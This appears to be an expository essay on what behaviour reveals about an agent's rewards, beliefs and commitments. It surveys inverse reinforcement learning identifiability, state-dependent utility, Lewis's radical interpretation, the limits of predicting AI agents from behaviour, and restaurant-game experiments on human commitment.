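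The formula also gives a reward function for every policy that assigns each action a nonzero probability. If the woman tossed weighted coins, or acted purely from habit, the observer could still describe her as pursuing a reward. So as long as he puts no restrictions on the reward function, her behaviour in one environment can't show that his model of her is wrong.

*Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the result to continuous states and actions, and adds that rewards in situations the agent never reaches are also undetermined. The agents in Cao and colleagues' theorem differ slightly from Boltzmann-rational ones, who calculate the value of each action as if they would choose perfectly from then on. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, illustrate the difference with two train journeys, one direct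 and the other slightly faster but only if the traveller makes all her connections. An agent who gets a bonus for varied choices, as in Cao and colleagues' theorem, tends to avoid plans that a single mistake would ruin, so she is more likely than a Boltzmann-rational agent to take the direct train. Behaviour also leaves one number per state undetermined for Boltzmann-rational agents.

### When the ambiguity matters

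Skalse and Abate show that the ambiguity does no harm if the observer uses the inferred reward only in the environment where he learned it. It can cause problems when he uses that reward in a new environment.

Suppose roadworks block the street, so that if the woman tries to cross from the right café she ends up back where she started. Staying and setting out now differ only in their immediate rewards. She will still set out half the time if her rewards are those in the first column of the table, but only 27 percent of the time if they are those in the last.

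The observer can predict her response to some other changes. If the left café starts giving out free biscuits, and he knows what a biscuit is worth to her, he can add that amount to the left café's reward in either set and get the same prediction. Rawat and Rust report more general results showing that some predictions about new circumstances hold for all rewards that fit the observed behaviour.

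Economists often need such predictions to work out how people would respond to a policy nobody has tried. Rawat and Rust give the example of Denmark, where taxes on new cars have long been so high, and have changed so little, that researchers couldn't tell from past sales what a cut would do. They instead estimated what Danish drivers wanted from cars and simulated lower taxes. Their forecasts depended on estimating those preferences correctly as well as fitting past purchases.

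### Assumptions that narrow the set

The simplest way to choose among the candidates is to assume something about the reward, for instance that it depends only on which café the woman is in. Under that assumption, no reward fits her behaviour. When she is on the right, she stays and crosses equally often, which would mean the cafés are equally good. But when she is on the left, she usually stays, which would mean the left one is better. Cao and colleagues give a general test for whether a reward of this kind exists.

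If she instead ended up in the left café 80 percent of the time from either side, an hour on the left would have to be worth 2.77 more to her than an hour on the right, and the two values would be fixed except for a constant added to both. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) states the condition the environment must meet for this assumption to determine the reward.

Another common approach is to assume the reward for one action in every state. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) suggests that an outside option, such as not buying anything, might reasonably get a reward of 0. This leaves exactly as many unknown rewards as the policy can determine, but Rawat and Rust warn that the choice is "far from innocuous". If the observer assumes that staying is worth 0 in both cafés, he will conclude that the original woman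 loses 1.86 by crossing from the left and gains 0.47 by crossing from the right. These rewards fit her behaviour as well as the others, but because he has assumed that the cafés themselves don't differ, he has to explain her behaviour by how much she enjoys the walk in each direction.

*Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) makes the weaker assumption that the reward is sparse or has low rank, which roughly means that it has a simple structure. But people's desires may not be simple, and their behaviour in a single environment wouldn't show that the assumption was false.

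### Watching the same agent elsewhere

More evidence can also identify the reward, without assumptions about the reward itself. Cao and colleagues proved that an observer can recover a reward function, up to an added constant, from two policies that it produces under different discount factors or in different environments, provided that the two situations differ sufficiently.

In the café example, any two discount factors are enough. Suppose the observer also learns what the woman would do if the future didn't matter to her. If she would cross half the time when she is on the right, crossing itself is as good for her as staying, and if she would cross 27 percent of the time, it is worse by 1. Once he knows this difference, he can work out from her usual behaviour how much better off she expects to be on the left.

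Cao and colleagues tried this on a randomly generated problem with ten states and five actions. They first searched for a reward using one policy, with a discount factor of 0.95, from six random starting points. Each search found a reward that reproduced the policy almost exactly but was wrong. When they added the policy for a discount factor of 0.25, the searches recovered the true reward up to a constant, with errors about a tenth as large.

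Few people will change their discount factor on request, but a deadline has a similar effect. Suppose both cafés close at six and the woman has no reason to care which one she is in at closing time. In the last hour she has no later visits to consider, so her choices show how much she dislikes crossing. In the hour before, she also considers where she will spend the last hour. A theorem in Cao and colleagues' paper implies that her policy for these two hours is enough, as long as her rewards don't change as closing time approaches.

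Changing the environment helps determine what she wants only if it changes where her actions lead. Repainting the cafés wouldn't help, since crossing the street would still take her to the other one. The roadworks would help, because the two candidate rewards predict different behaviour once the street is closed.

Amin and Singh considered an observer who can choose the agent's environments and even redesign them completely. The observer first finds the agent's best and worst states by pairing up the candidates and letting the agent either stay in a state or switch to its partner, which halves the number of candidates each time. He then offers a choice between a middling state for certain and a gamble between the best and the worst. If the agent is indifferent when the gamble has a 70 percent chance of the best state, the middling state is worth 0.7. He can test all the middling states at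 once and narrow down each value by repeatedly halving its possible range. For 1,000 states and an accuracy of 0.01, he needs about ten experiments to find the best state, ten to find the worst and seven for everything else, or 27 in total.

Few observers have that much control, so Amin and Singh also simulated an observer who could only add walls to a ten-by-ten grid. One square was worth 10 to the agent, five were worth 1 and the rest were worth nothing. They tried 100 mazes one at a time, with ten settings of a standard method for each, and even the best combination misjudged at least one square's reward by more than 5. Watching the agent in a series of mazes avoids this problem, because each new maze can rule out rewards that fitted the earlier ones.

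Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give the first guarantees on how much data such an observer needs. Their algorithm cycles through the available environments until it has a rough estimate of the reward, then picks whichever environment would most reduce the remaining uncertainty about the reward. They measure how much the agent would lose, in any of the environments, if somebody acted on the inferred reward in her place. This loss shrinks roughly in proportion to the number of rounds of observation, however many environments there are. In their experiments, the method needed up to five times fewer demonstrations than the alternatives to learn an equally good reward.

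So an observer can resolve the ambiguity for agents of this kind, but he needs to know how the agent chooses and to watch her in more than one set of circumstances while her desires stay the same.

### If the observer is wrong about how she chooses

All these theorems assume a particular link between rewards and choices. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) notes that if the assumed link is wrong, the calculation still returns a well-defined reward, but it may not be the agent's. The observer may get no warning of the mismatch.

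Some mistakes are harmless. If the observer assumes that λ is 2 when it is really 1, every reward that fits comes out twice as large, but the inferred rewards are still in the right proportions. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* explains that an observer can't use behaviour to separate the size of someone's rewards from the amount of noise in her choices.

A wrong discount factor is worse. Skalse and Abate prove that even a mild error in the discount factor, or in the transition probabilities, can lead to a very large error in the inferred reward. In the café example, suppose the woman's true rewards are those in the last column of the table, and the observer knows exactly how much she dislikes crossing in each direction. If he assumes that γ is 0.9 instead of 0.5, he will conclude that an hour staying on the left is worth only 0.58 more to her than an hour staying on the right, when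 the true difference is 1.47. No reward in which the cafés differ in value can produce her behaviour under both discount factors, so the true reward isn't among his candidates. A second discount factor is so informative for the same reason.

An observer who overlooks a constraint can easily get the transitions wrong. Someone who rarely goes out may seem to love staying at home, but *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* points out that she may be looking after children or have no transport she can use. Such cases come close to dropping the assumption that the observer knows her beliefs. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) studies how far an agent's behaviour leaves its beliefs about the world undetermined.

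Villin and colleagues have a more reassuring result. If the agent isn't quite optimal, or the observer assumes the wrong λ, their guarantees still hold with an extra error proportional to how far the agent falls short of optimal. But their observer knows how each environment works, so the guarantees don't cover the mistakes about transitions that Skalse and Abate warn about.

### People who change their minds about the gym

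Nearly all the methods described so far assume exponential discounting, in which each further step of delay shrinks a reward by the same factor. Psychologists have found that hyperbolic discounting, which gives a reward *t* steps away a weight such as 1/(1 + *t*), often describes people better. Skalse and Abate (2025), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, explain the difference with the example of a gym.

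Buying a membership has a utility of −1, exercising has a utility of −16, and the benefits, which come one step after exercising, have a utility of 30. Going home has a utility of 0. The agent divides utilities one step away by 2 and those two steps away by 3. Before buying the membership, the agent values the whole plan at −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1, so it prefers the plan to going home. After buying it, the agent values exercising at −16 + 30/2 = −1 and would rather go home.

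Skalse and Abate define three ways of responding to this. A *resolute* agent sticks to the preferences she had at the start, so she buys the membership and exercises. A *naïve* agent doesn't foresee that her preferences will change, so she buys the membership but then goes home instead of exercising. A *sophisticated* agent foresees that she wouldn't exercise, so she never buys it. Under exponential discounting, all three would behave identically.

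An observer who wrongly assumes exponential discounting will misread the naïve agent. She buys a membership and goes straight home. If the observer treats her choices as optimal for an exponential discounter, he has to conclude that she doesn't mind paying for memberships or that she enjoys it.

An observer who knows exactly how an agent discounts still can't fully recover her reward. Skalse and Abate prove that for naïve and sophisticated agents who choose with some noise, one number per state again remains free. This matters if the observer wants to know what would be best for the agent if she weighed the future consistently. In nearly every environment of the kind they study, whatever her true reward, some other reward produces exactly the same behaviour but has a different best policy under exponential discounting. The only possible exception is when the exponential rate matches her discount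 on the first step, which is 0.5 for the gym-goer. The observer therefore can't tell from the gym-goer's behaviour whether she ought to exercise by her own standards.

The resolute agent resembles someone with a commitment, since she carries out a plan that she would no longer choose, but her behaviour doesn't show this either. If the immediate reward for exercising were −14 instead of −16, exercising would be worth −14 + 15, or 1, after she had bought the membership, and a naïve agent would exercise too. An observer who sees a woman join a gym and use it can't tell whether she is holding herself to an earlier decision or doesn't mind exercise very much. Skalse and Abate also leave open exactly how ambiguous a resolute agent's reward is, partly because her actions can depend on how long ago she started as well as on where she is now.

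### What a fully recovered reward leaves out

Suppose someone observes the walker between two restaurants and correctly infers her reward function up to a constant. The function gives both lunches the same value, because she wants them equally. But it would be the same whether she had settled on the left restaurant, the right one or neither. The observer could predict how often she will eat at each restaurant over a year, but not where she has decided to eat today.

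Economists often interpret the randomness in these models differently. Rawat and Rust explain that in economics, the agent always takes the best action, but her reward includes momentary influences that she can see and the observer can't. On this reading, the lunches are never quite tied, and if she goes left, something made left slightly more attractive at that moment.

This gives her first step a cause, but it doesn't describe a lasting decision. The standard version of the model draws new momentary influences at every step, independently of the previous ones. If a friend calls the walker back to the midpoint after her first step, the model again gives each direction an even chance, whichever one she had chosen.

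## Can beliefs and goals be separated when both are unknown?

Most theorems about rewards assume that the observer already knows how the agent thinks the world works. If the observer must infer both the agent's beliefs and its desires, even a trivial choice has several explanations.

Suppose a woman takes an umbrella to work, although carrying it lowers her utility by 1. She may think there is a 20 percent chance of rain and value staying dry in the rain at 10, or she may think there is a 50 percent chance and value staying dry at 4. The expected benefit is 2 in both cases (0.2 × 10 and 0.5 × 4). Giving her a heavier umbrella doesn't do much to help an observer tell which is true, because either way she will leave it at home once carrying it lowers her utility by more than 2. Her choices reveal the product of the probability and the benefit, but neither number separately.

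### Betting on the rain

The observer could offer the agent bets. If she will pay up to 20p for a ticket that pays £1 when it rains, she seems to think that rain has a 20 percent chance. But this assumes that a pound is worth as much to her on a wet day as on a dry one. Suppose instead that she thinks rain has a 50 percent chance, and that she values everything at 0.4 times its usual worth in the rain and 1.6 times its usual worth in dry weather. Each option has the same expected utility under both explanations.

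| Option | 20 percent chance of rain, same values in any weather | 50 percent chance of rain, values depend on the weather |
|---|---|---|
| Staying dry if it rains | 0.2 × 10 = 2 | 0.5 × 4 = 2 |
| Carrying the umbrella whatever the weather | 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 1 = 1 (cost) | 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 1.6 = 1 (cost) |
| A ticket that pays £1 if it rains | 0.2 × 1 = 0.2 | 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2 |
| A ticket that pays £1 if it stays dry | 0.8 × 1 = 0.8 | 0.5 × 1.6 = 0.8 |

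The weights come from dividing the old probabilities by the new ones, since 0.2/0.5 is 0.4 and 0.8/0.5 is 1.6. The same trick works for any number of possible states of the world. If *p* gives the original probabilities, *u* the original utilities and *q* any other probabilities with no zeros, then in each state *s*

p(*s*) × u = q(*s*) × [p(*s*)/q(*s*)] × u

so an observer can replace *p* with *q* and put the difference into the utilities. Baccelli (2019), in *The Problem of State-Dependent Utility*, explains why this is awkward for the best-known theory of how choices reveal beliefs. In 1954, Leonard Savage stated a set of conditions on choices and proved that anyone who meets them chooses as if she were maximising expected utility, with exactly one probability for each event. The proof of uniqueness, however, considers only utilities that don't depend on the state. Savage's conditions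 do exclude someone who prefers tea to ice cream in the rain and ice cream to tea in the sun. They don't exclude someone who ranks everything the same way in all weathers but cares less about all of it when it rains.

Frank Ramsey had earlier tried to start from an event that the person doesn't care about for its own sake. If she is indifferent between winning a prize when it happens and winning the same prize when it doesn't, she presumably gives it a probability of one half. Baccelli replies with an example about two currencies. Suppose someone is indifferent between winning 100 crowns if the government survives a vote and winning 100 crowns if it falls. A crown will buy one florin if the government survives, but only half a florin if it falls. If florins are what have a steady value for her, the prize is worth twice as much to her if the government survives, so her indifference implies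 that she gives survival a probability of one third. We can't tell from her choices which currency has the steady value.

### What would fix the probabilities

The simplest remedy is to assume that utilities don't depend on the state. This is often reasonable, but Baccelli points out that no choice could confirm it, so someone who relies on it hasn't derived the beliefs from behaviour alone.

Choices can do more if the agent has some influence over events. Suppose the woman can leave work early or late at no cost to herself, and her chance of getting caught in the rain is 0.2 if she leaves early and 0.5 if she leaves late. She will leave late if she has bet on getting wet, and early if she has bet on staying dry. An observer who wants to turn the 0.2 into 0.5 has to multiply every probability of rain by 2.5 and make everything in the rain count 0.4 times as much. But when she leaves late,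 the same multiplication gives a probability of 1.25, which is impossible. Smaller changes fail too. If he multiplies probabilities of rain by *a* and probabilities of dry weather by *b*, the results have to add up to 1 both times:

0.2*a* + 0.8*b* = 1 and 0.5*a* + 0.5*b* = 1

The only solution is *a* = *b* = 1, which leaves her probabilities unchanged.

Baccelli proves a general version, which requires as many independent sets of probabilities as there are states. It also requires that the rain's effect on how much things matter to her be the same whichever bet she has made. This is weaker than assuming that the rain has no such effect, but choices can't confirm it either.

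Some decision theorists had concluded that choices can reveal beliefs only when people influence events. Baccelli shows that the choices of certain cautious agents can reveal their beliefs even without such influence. Suppose a man can't affect the rain but thinks its chance is between 0.2 and 0.5, and judges each option by the worst probability in that range. He uses 0.2 for a bet on rain and 0.5 for a bet on dry weather, so the two equations apply to him too. But the range his choices reveal may reflect his dislike of uncertainty as well as his beliefs.

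If an ordinary expected-utility maximiser can't affect the weather, her bets can show that her probability of rain isn't 0 or 1, but no set of bets can narrow it down further. To do that, an observer needs an assumption about her values or another kind of evidence, such as her answer when he asks how likely she thinks rain is.

### Solving for Karl

*Radical Interpretation* (1974), by the philosopher David Lewis, poses a more general form of this problem. It imagines someone who knows every physical fact about a man called Karl, including his brain states and his whole history, but nothing about his mind. This person must work out what Karl believes, what he desires and what his words mean. Lewis uses the imaginary interpreter only to illustrate his main question, which is how the physical facts determine the mental ones.

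Lewis proposes six principles that an interpretation should satisfy, at least approximately. Four concern language. The other two apply directly to the umbrella:

- The Rationalization Principle requires Karl's beliefs and desires to give him good reasons for what he does. Ideally, whatever he does has the highest expected utility of the things he could have done.
- The Principle of Charity requires Karl to believe and desire roughly what he ought to. In practice, this means what the interpreter would have believed and desired after a life like Karl's.

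Rationalization is consistent with both explanations of why Karl takes an umbrella, but an interpreter can use charity to choose between them. If Karl has just read a reliable forecast that gives a 20 percent chance of rain, he ought to have a credence of about 0.2, and the value he puts on staying dry is then about 10. An interpreter who claimed he was 50 percent sure of rain would have to explain why he ignored the forecast.

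Lewis attributes only beliefs and desires to Karl, hoping that all other attitudes will turn out to be patterns of these two. He adds that any attitude that can't be analysed this way should go on the list as well. If Bratman is right that intentions can't be reduced to beliefs and desires, the interpreter has to work them out too, but none of Lewis's six principles covers how intentions normally behave.

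In *Belief and the basis of meaning* (1974), Donald Davidson argues that an interpreter can't begin with a detailed list of a speaker's beliefs and intentions, and so has to work out what she means and what she believes together. For example, a speaker might agree with a sentence the interpreter doesn't understand as dark clouds gather. The sentence could mean that rain is coming and she is right, or that the sun is coming out and she is badly mistaken. Davidson's principle of charity favours the first interpretation because it makes more of her beliefs true.

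### Does charity do enough?

In *Radical Interpretation and Decision Theory*, Hattiangadi and Stefánsson argue that neither philosopher's method works. On their reading, both methods rely on Richard Jeffrey's decision theory to infer degrees of belief from choices. Jeffrey's theory requires less of people than Savage's, but in general a person's preferences then determine only products of probability and utility, as with the umbrella. In one of their examples, Karla hopes for a successful career and has views about whether it will snow in London and in Copenhagen. She may think that success and snow in Copenhagen are more likely to occur together than success and snow in London, but an interpreter can't tell from her preferences which combination she considers more likely.

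For Davidson, this uncertainty extends to meaning. If one set of probabilities gives a sentence 0.6 and another gives it 0.4, an interpreter who counts anything above 0.5 as believed doesn't know whether Karla believes it. The interpreter then has no fixed set of beliefs to make true when applying the principle of charity.

Stronger theories have other problems. Savage's theory assumes that Karla has preferences about acts that lead to the same result in every state. One such act would have to give humanity the same future whether or not a meteorite kills everyone next year. Ordinary people don't have preferences about such acts, and nobody could offer Karla one to see what she chose. James Joyce's theory fixes the probabilities by adding comparisons of confidence to the preferences, but those comparisons are part of what the interpreter was trying to find out.

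In *Radical Misinterpretation*, Elliott thinks critics often misunderstand Lewis, including about the role of these mathematical results. On Elliott's reading, everyday psychology defines belief and desire by what they normally do, and an important part of what they do is make people roughly sensible. Lewis wrote that everyday psychology "credits us with a modicum of rationality", and he didn't expect anyone to be an ideal maximiser.

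One of Hattiangadi and Stefánsson's objections is that an interpreter can't apply charity without first knowing what evidence Karla has, which already requires knowing something about her mind. Elliott quotes a later suggestion of Lewis's that helps here. If round things in front of the eyes typically cause a certain state, that state is probably the experience of seeing something round. An interpreter could therefore identify much of Karla's evidence from its causes, but would still need to know how she reasons from it. Lewis's answer is that she reasons roughly as the interpreter does. That probably settles what she believes after reading a weather forecast, but is less likely to settle which of two doubtful things she finds slightly more probable.

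Lewis came to rely on charity even more. Wolfgang Schwarz explains that on Lewis's later view, quite different beliefs and desires can fit exactly the same observations and behaviour. Charity therefore has to favour interpretations on which people think emeralds are green over those on which they think emeralds are "grue" (green if examined before a certain future date and blue otherwise). It also has to rule out interpretations that give someone a basic desire for a saucer of mud.

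### Ignorance, or no fact to know?

If two interpretations satisfy every principle equally well, either one is right and nobody can tell which, or there is no fact about which is right. Davidson did not see the second possibility as much of a problem. He compared rival interpretations to the Fahrenheit and Centigrade scales, which describe the same temperatures with different numbers.

Lewis accepted some indeterminacy, such as in the confused desires of a compulsive thief, where no interpretation satisfies all the principles. But he refused to accept that two very different interpretations could both satisfy them perfectly. If anyone proved that they could, he said, it would show only that "we have not yet found all the constraints". Hattiangadi and Stefánsson assume that Karla's beliefs are usually definite. If she really is more confident of snow in Copenhagen, a method that can't discover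 this has failed, and they doubt that anyone will find further constraints to fix it.

The comparison with temperature scales doesn't fit the umbrella case. 20 degrees Centigrade and 68 degrees Fahrenheit are the same temperature, but a woman whose credence in rain is 0.2 disagrees with one whose credence is 0.5, because only the first thinks rain is less likely than not. An observer who has seen only her choices also knows far less than Lewis's interpreter, who knows what she has read and what is going on in her brain. So the ambiguity in her choices is no reason to think that there is no fact about her credence, and in an ordinary case like this the observer probably just doesn't know what it is.

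### Does she want to stay dry?

So far the observer has assumed that the woman acts sensibly on whatever she believes and wants. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, drop this assumption. They describe a person by a reward function and a *planner*, which is whatever turns her rewards into behaviour, including her reasoning, biases and mistakes. The observer has to infer both from her policy, which Armstrong and Mindermann assume he knows in full from the start.

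They prove that for any policy and any reward function, some planner connects the two. The woman with the umbrella therefore fits all of these descriptions:

| Her planner | What she wants |
|---|---|
| Fairly sensible, with ordinary human biases | To stay dry |
| The exact opposite, so that she does what a sensible person with the opposite desires would do | To get wet |
| Takes whichever action has the highest immediate reward | To do whatever she in fact does, in every situation |
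| Takes whichever action has the lowest immediate reward | Not to do whatever she in fact does |
| Produces the same behaviour whatever she wants | Nothing |

When an observer knows how an agent chooses, he can often resolve the ambiguity in her rewards by watching her in different environments. That doesn't help here, because the descriptions predict the same behaviour in every environment. Yet someone who wants to help her should hand her an umbrella if one description is right and hide it if another is. Armstrong and Mindermann draw on an earlier theorem to show that, whatever policy a helper follows, there is some reward function for which it falls short of the best policy by at least half of the largest possible shortfall. Her behaviour can't rule that reward function out.

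### Why the simplest explanation may be wrong

Scientists often deal with rival explanations by choosing the simplest, and the second description sounds needlessly complicated. Armstrong and Mindermann test this idea by measuring the complexity of a description as the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Their argument goes roughly like this:

1. Applying a planner to a reward function produces the policy. A program for the planner and the reward therefore needs only a short addition to become a program for the policy, so no pair can be much simpler than the policy itself.
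2. The last three descriptions in the table need only the policy and a few extra instructions. They are therefore about as simple as any description can be.
3. The second description is the first with two minus signs added, one for the planner and one for the reward. It is almost exactly as simple as the first.
4. The first description probably contains a lot of information that the policy doesn't. It has to state how strong each of her biases is and which of her actions are mistakes. In one experiment, irrelevant digits from people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for things, and the effect seemed to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. A sensible description would have to include details like these.

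The fourth step is a conjecture, which Armstrong and Mindermann support with examples. The other steps assume a reasonable programming language, because one could design a language in which the sensible description is the shortest. But the third step is a problem by itself, because even if the sensible description were simpler than Armstrong and Mindermann think, it would still be tied in simplicity with one in which the woman wants the opposite of everything she seems to want.

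### What people assume about each other

People often agree about what someone else wants and whether that person has made a mistake. Armstrong and Mindermann infer from this that people share assumptions about what others are likely to want and what counts as reasonable behaviour. They call these *normative assumptions*, and argue that nobody could have learned them from observation alone. They also cite evidence that this agreement is limited. Americans and Indians, for example, explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways, and people in another study disagreed about which choice in a well-known gambling problem was rational.

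Lewis's principles are normative assumptions of this kind, but Elliott's reading gives them a different status. If desires are by definition states that more or less sensibly guide what people do, then the woman who wants to get wet and always does the opposite isn't a serious possibility, and anyone who describes her that way is misusing the word "desire".

That seems right about the extreme descriptions, but it doesn't help with ordinary cases, such as a man who says he wants to stop smoking and lights another cigarette. He may want to stop but have little self-control, or he may want to smoke and be embarrassed about it. Either description would make him an ordinary, moderately sensible person.

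Skalse and Abate describe attempts to make the assumptions more precise by building in findings about people, such as hyperbolic discounting or risk aversion. They report that Chan and colleagues found in 2021 that a wrong model of how people choose can cause large errors in the inferred reward, and that better models reduce these errors. Shah and colleagues tried in 2019 to learn the planner from data instead, but ran into considerable practical difficulties.

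Another option is to define the agent as perfectly rational. Wilson, Albarracin and colleagues (2026), in *Active Inference*, use a framework in which the agent always chooses the best action by the framework's own standard. They attribute any strange behaviour to the agent's beliefs, preferences or model of the world. This leaves fewer things to infer, but the smoker then has to have unusual beliefs or want the cigarette, because the framework doesn't allow for mistakes in how he chooses.

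An observer looking for commitments has to make a similar choice. When the walker passes up a free dessert at the right restaurant, she may be sticking to her decision, or she may dislike desserts or suspect a trick. The observer can't count her persistence as evidence of commitment without assuming something about her tastes and beliefs.

### Two models of the same patients

Armstrong and Mindermann's rival descriptions all predict the same behaviour, but only because their observer already knows the whole policy. Real observers usually see an agent in some environments and want to know what it will do in others. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Alexis Bellot, Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt study when such predictions are possible. They assume an artificial agent maximises expected utility according to its own model of the world. The observer knows the agent's utility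 function but can't see its model.

They also assume that the agent is *grounded*, meaning it is right about the effects of each of its possible decisions in its training environment. This is plausible for an agent that has tried all the options many times. A grounded agent can still be wrong about how those effects come about.

Their example is a medical AI that chooses between two treatments, A and B. There are five equally common types of patient, but nobody can tell which type a patient is. The observer sees only each patient's blood pressure, treatment and outcome. Then some patients start taking a second drug, which fixes their blood pressure at the level that types 1 and 4 already have. The table lists which treatments would work for each type according to two models the AI might have.

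| Patient type | In training, both models | With the second drug, first model | With the second drug, second model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | B | B | B |
| 2 | B | Neither | A |
| 3 | A | B | A |
| 4 | A or B | A or B | A or B |
| 5 | Neither | B | A |
| Patients helped by A | 40% | 20% | 80% |
| Patients helped by B | 60% | 80% | 40% |

Both models fit the training data perfectly, and an AI with either would prefer B in training. Once patients take the second drug, an AI with the first model will still prefer B, but one with the second model will switch to A. The observer could not predict which will happen from any amount of training data.

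### When a choice can be ruled out

The observer knows how some patients would respond with the drug, because types 1 and 4 already have the blood pressure that it produces, and the training data show how they respond. These types make up 40 percent of patients. The other 60 percent could respond in any way. Treatment B works for both known types, so with the drug it could help 40 to 100 percent of patients. Treatment A works for one of them and could help 20 to 80 percent. These ranges overlap, so the AI could believe that either treatment is better.

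Bellot and colleagues prove that an observer can rule out a choice exactly when some alternative's worst case is better than that choice's best case. Suppose that 90 percent of patients already had the blood pressure in question. Suppose also that 70 percent of all patients had this blood pressure and responded to B, and that 30 percent had it and responded to A. With the drug, B would then help at least 70 percent of patients. A would help at most 40 percent, which is the 30 percent plus the 10 percent who did not already have that blood pressure. Any grounded AI would therefore prefer B, whatever else it believed.

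An observer can predict more when the new situation was already common in training. He can also narrow the bounds by observing an agent that is grounded in several environments. But if the AI learns that something about blood pressure has changed but not what, the observer can't rule out any choice, however much training data he has. Knowing how common each blood pressure is in the new population can help, but it isn't always enough. In one version of the example, the AI moves to older patients, 90 percent of whom have high blood pressure, up from 40 percent, and the bounds still don't exclude either treatment.

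Some of an agent's beliefs are even harder to infer. Bellot and colleagues say that an AI "intends" to be fair if it believes that a patient's result would have been the same, on average, had the patient belonged to another group. They prove that any behaviour by a grounded agent is compatible with this belief, so nobody can conclude from behaviour alone that the AI intends to be unfair. "Intends" here describes what the AI believes about alternative situations and doesn't require it to have settled on anything.

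All these bounds assume that the observer knows what the AI is trying to achieve. If it has learned to pursue something slightly different from recovery, he is uncertain about both its beliefs and its goal. Bellot and colleagues consider an AI that pursues its own measure of health, which agrees with the official one in at least 90 percent of cases where the official measure counts the patient as healthy. In the worst case, B is then 64 percentage points behind A, rather than 40. If the observer knows nothing about how the two measures are related, the worst case is 100 points behind, so he can infer nothing from the AI's past behaviour about which treatment it will choose.

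The predictions also depend on the AI reconsidering its choice when circumstances change. An AI that settled on A before the second drug arrived, and didn't reconsider, could keep prescribing A even when its beliefs and goals favoured B.

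## Do commitments show in behaviour in ways that beliefs and desires do not explain?

If a walker has settled on the restaurant on the left, her commitment should show when something disturbs her walk and makes the one on the right the better choice.

### Two steps left, then a push

Two walkers are Boltzmann-rational with β set to 1, as in the earlier example of inverse planning. The committed walker picked a restaurant at random before setting off and cares only about the distance to it. The uncommitted walker cares about the distance to whichever restaurant is nearer.

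1. An observer sees two steps left from the midpoint. A walker committed to the left restaurant takes each of them with probability 0.88, and one committed to the right restaurant with probability 0.12. The observer doesn't know which she picked, so he averages: 0.5 × 0.88² + 0.5 × 0.12² = 0.40.
2. The uncommitted walker takes the first step left with probability 0.5. The left restaurant is then nearer, so she takes the next with probability 0.88. Together that makes 0.44.
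3. A crowd coming out of a theatre now carries her from stone −2 to stone 1. The right restaurant is nine steps away and the left one eleven.
4. She steps left. An uncommitted walker would do this with probability 0.12. A committed walker who has already taken two steps left is almost certainly heading for the left restaurant, and would do it with probability 0.87.

The steps before the push hardly favour either description, but the step after it favours commitment by about seven to one. Another step left, from the midpoint, would multiply those odds by 1.8, and after that the two walkers behave alike again. The strength of this evidence also depends on how reliably the observer thinks she steps towards her goal. If he thinks she is very erratic and sets β at 0.1, the step after the push favours commitment by only 1.1 to 1.

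### Players who went back

Cheng and colleagues designed their restaurant game to produce moments like this. Fifty students steered the hungry figure across a 15-by-15 grid, starting at the same distance from both restaurants. In the instructions, the researchers told students to reach either restaurant in as few steps as possible, offered a small bonus for doing so, and didn't mention intentions. They also warned students that each step had a 10 percent chance of drifting randomly into a nearby cell.

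The drifts were random for the first nine rounds. In the tenth, the program waited until the player first moved towards one restaurant and away from the other. It then put the figure in the cell on the opposite side, nearer to the other restaurant. No player noticed anything different about that round. Thirty-five of the 50 players still went to the restaurant they had first headed for. None of 50 simulated players did. They maximised expected reward, apart from some random error, so they went to the nearer restaurant.

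The difference between people and simulations depends partly on how much error the simulation includes, since a more erratic simulated player would sometimes take the longer walk. But error alone wouldn't send players to the more distant restaurant more than half the time, and 35 out of 50 is reliably more than half. Random drifts in earlier rounds also sometimes left the original restaurant further away. People kept to it in 12 of 14 such cases, and the simulation in none of 10.

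Players were more likely to stick with their first restaurant if they had taken longer to reveal it. Each extra step before the revealing move raised the odds by about 22 percent. Cheng and colleagues take this as a sign that longer deliberation produces firmer commitment. But players who revealed their choice late had also walked further, so they may have been reluctant to waste the effort they had already made.

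### Giving up the other option

In another experiment, 20 players came to crossroads where two paths were equally short. One path led to only one of the restaurants, and the other kept both within reach. The simulated reward-maximisers had no preference between the paths, but people did, and it depended on how far they had walked:

| Steps before the crossroads | Players taking the path to one restaurant |
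|---|---|
| 0 | 43% |
| 1 | 44% |
| 2 | 65% |
| 4 | 86% |
| 6 | 80% |

The first two figures aren't reliably different from half. When Cheng and colleagues repeated the experiment online, players who had walked four steps took the one-restaurant path 64 percent of the time, compared with 34 percent for players who started at the crossroads. The second figure was reliably less than half this time, so players at the crossroads seemed to be keeping their options open. A separate group saw the same walls with each restaurant moved slightly, so that both paths kept both restaurants within reach. Their choices were close to even, which suggests that the layout of the walls didn't cause the other groups' preferences.

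Cheng and colleagues call this preference "self-binding", after Ulysses. It is harder to explain than going back after a drift. The two paths are equally short, so a player who wants lunch soon has no reason to prefer one. A player who has settled on the left restaurant has no obvious reason to prefer one either, because the open path gets her there just as quickly. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that an agent that simply picked one restaurant and stuck to it would go back after a drift but wouldn't bind itself.

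### The next dot

Their last experiment tested whether people settle on a later goal while still pursuing an earlier one. Twenty players steered a figure around a grid to eat dots, as in Pac-Man. The screen always showed two dots, with a new one appearing whenever the player ate one. If players had already planned to go to the remaining dot next, they should have favoured it over a new dot at the same distance.

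Players favoured the old dot only slightly, choosing it about 57 percent of the time when the distances were equal. They started moving towards it sooner, after 353 milliseconds on average, compared with 405 for the new dot. When one dot was five steps further away than the other, players chose the more distant one 17 percent of the time if it was the old dot and 4 percent if it was the new one. The simulation showed no such bias.

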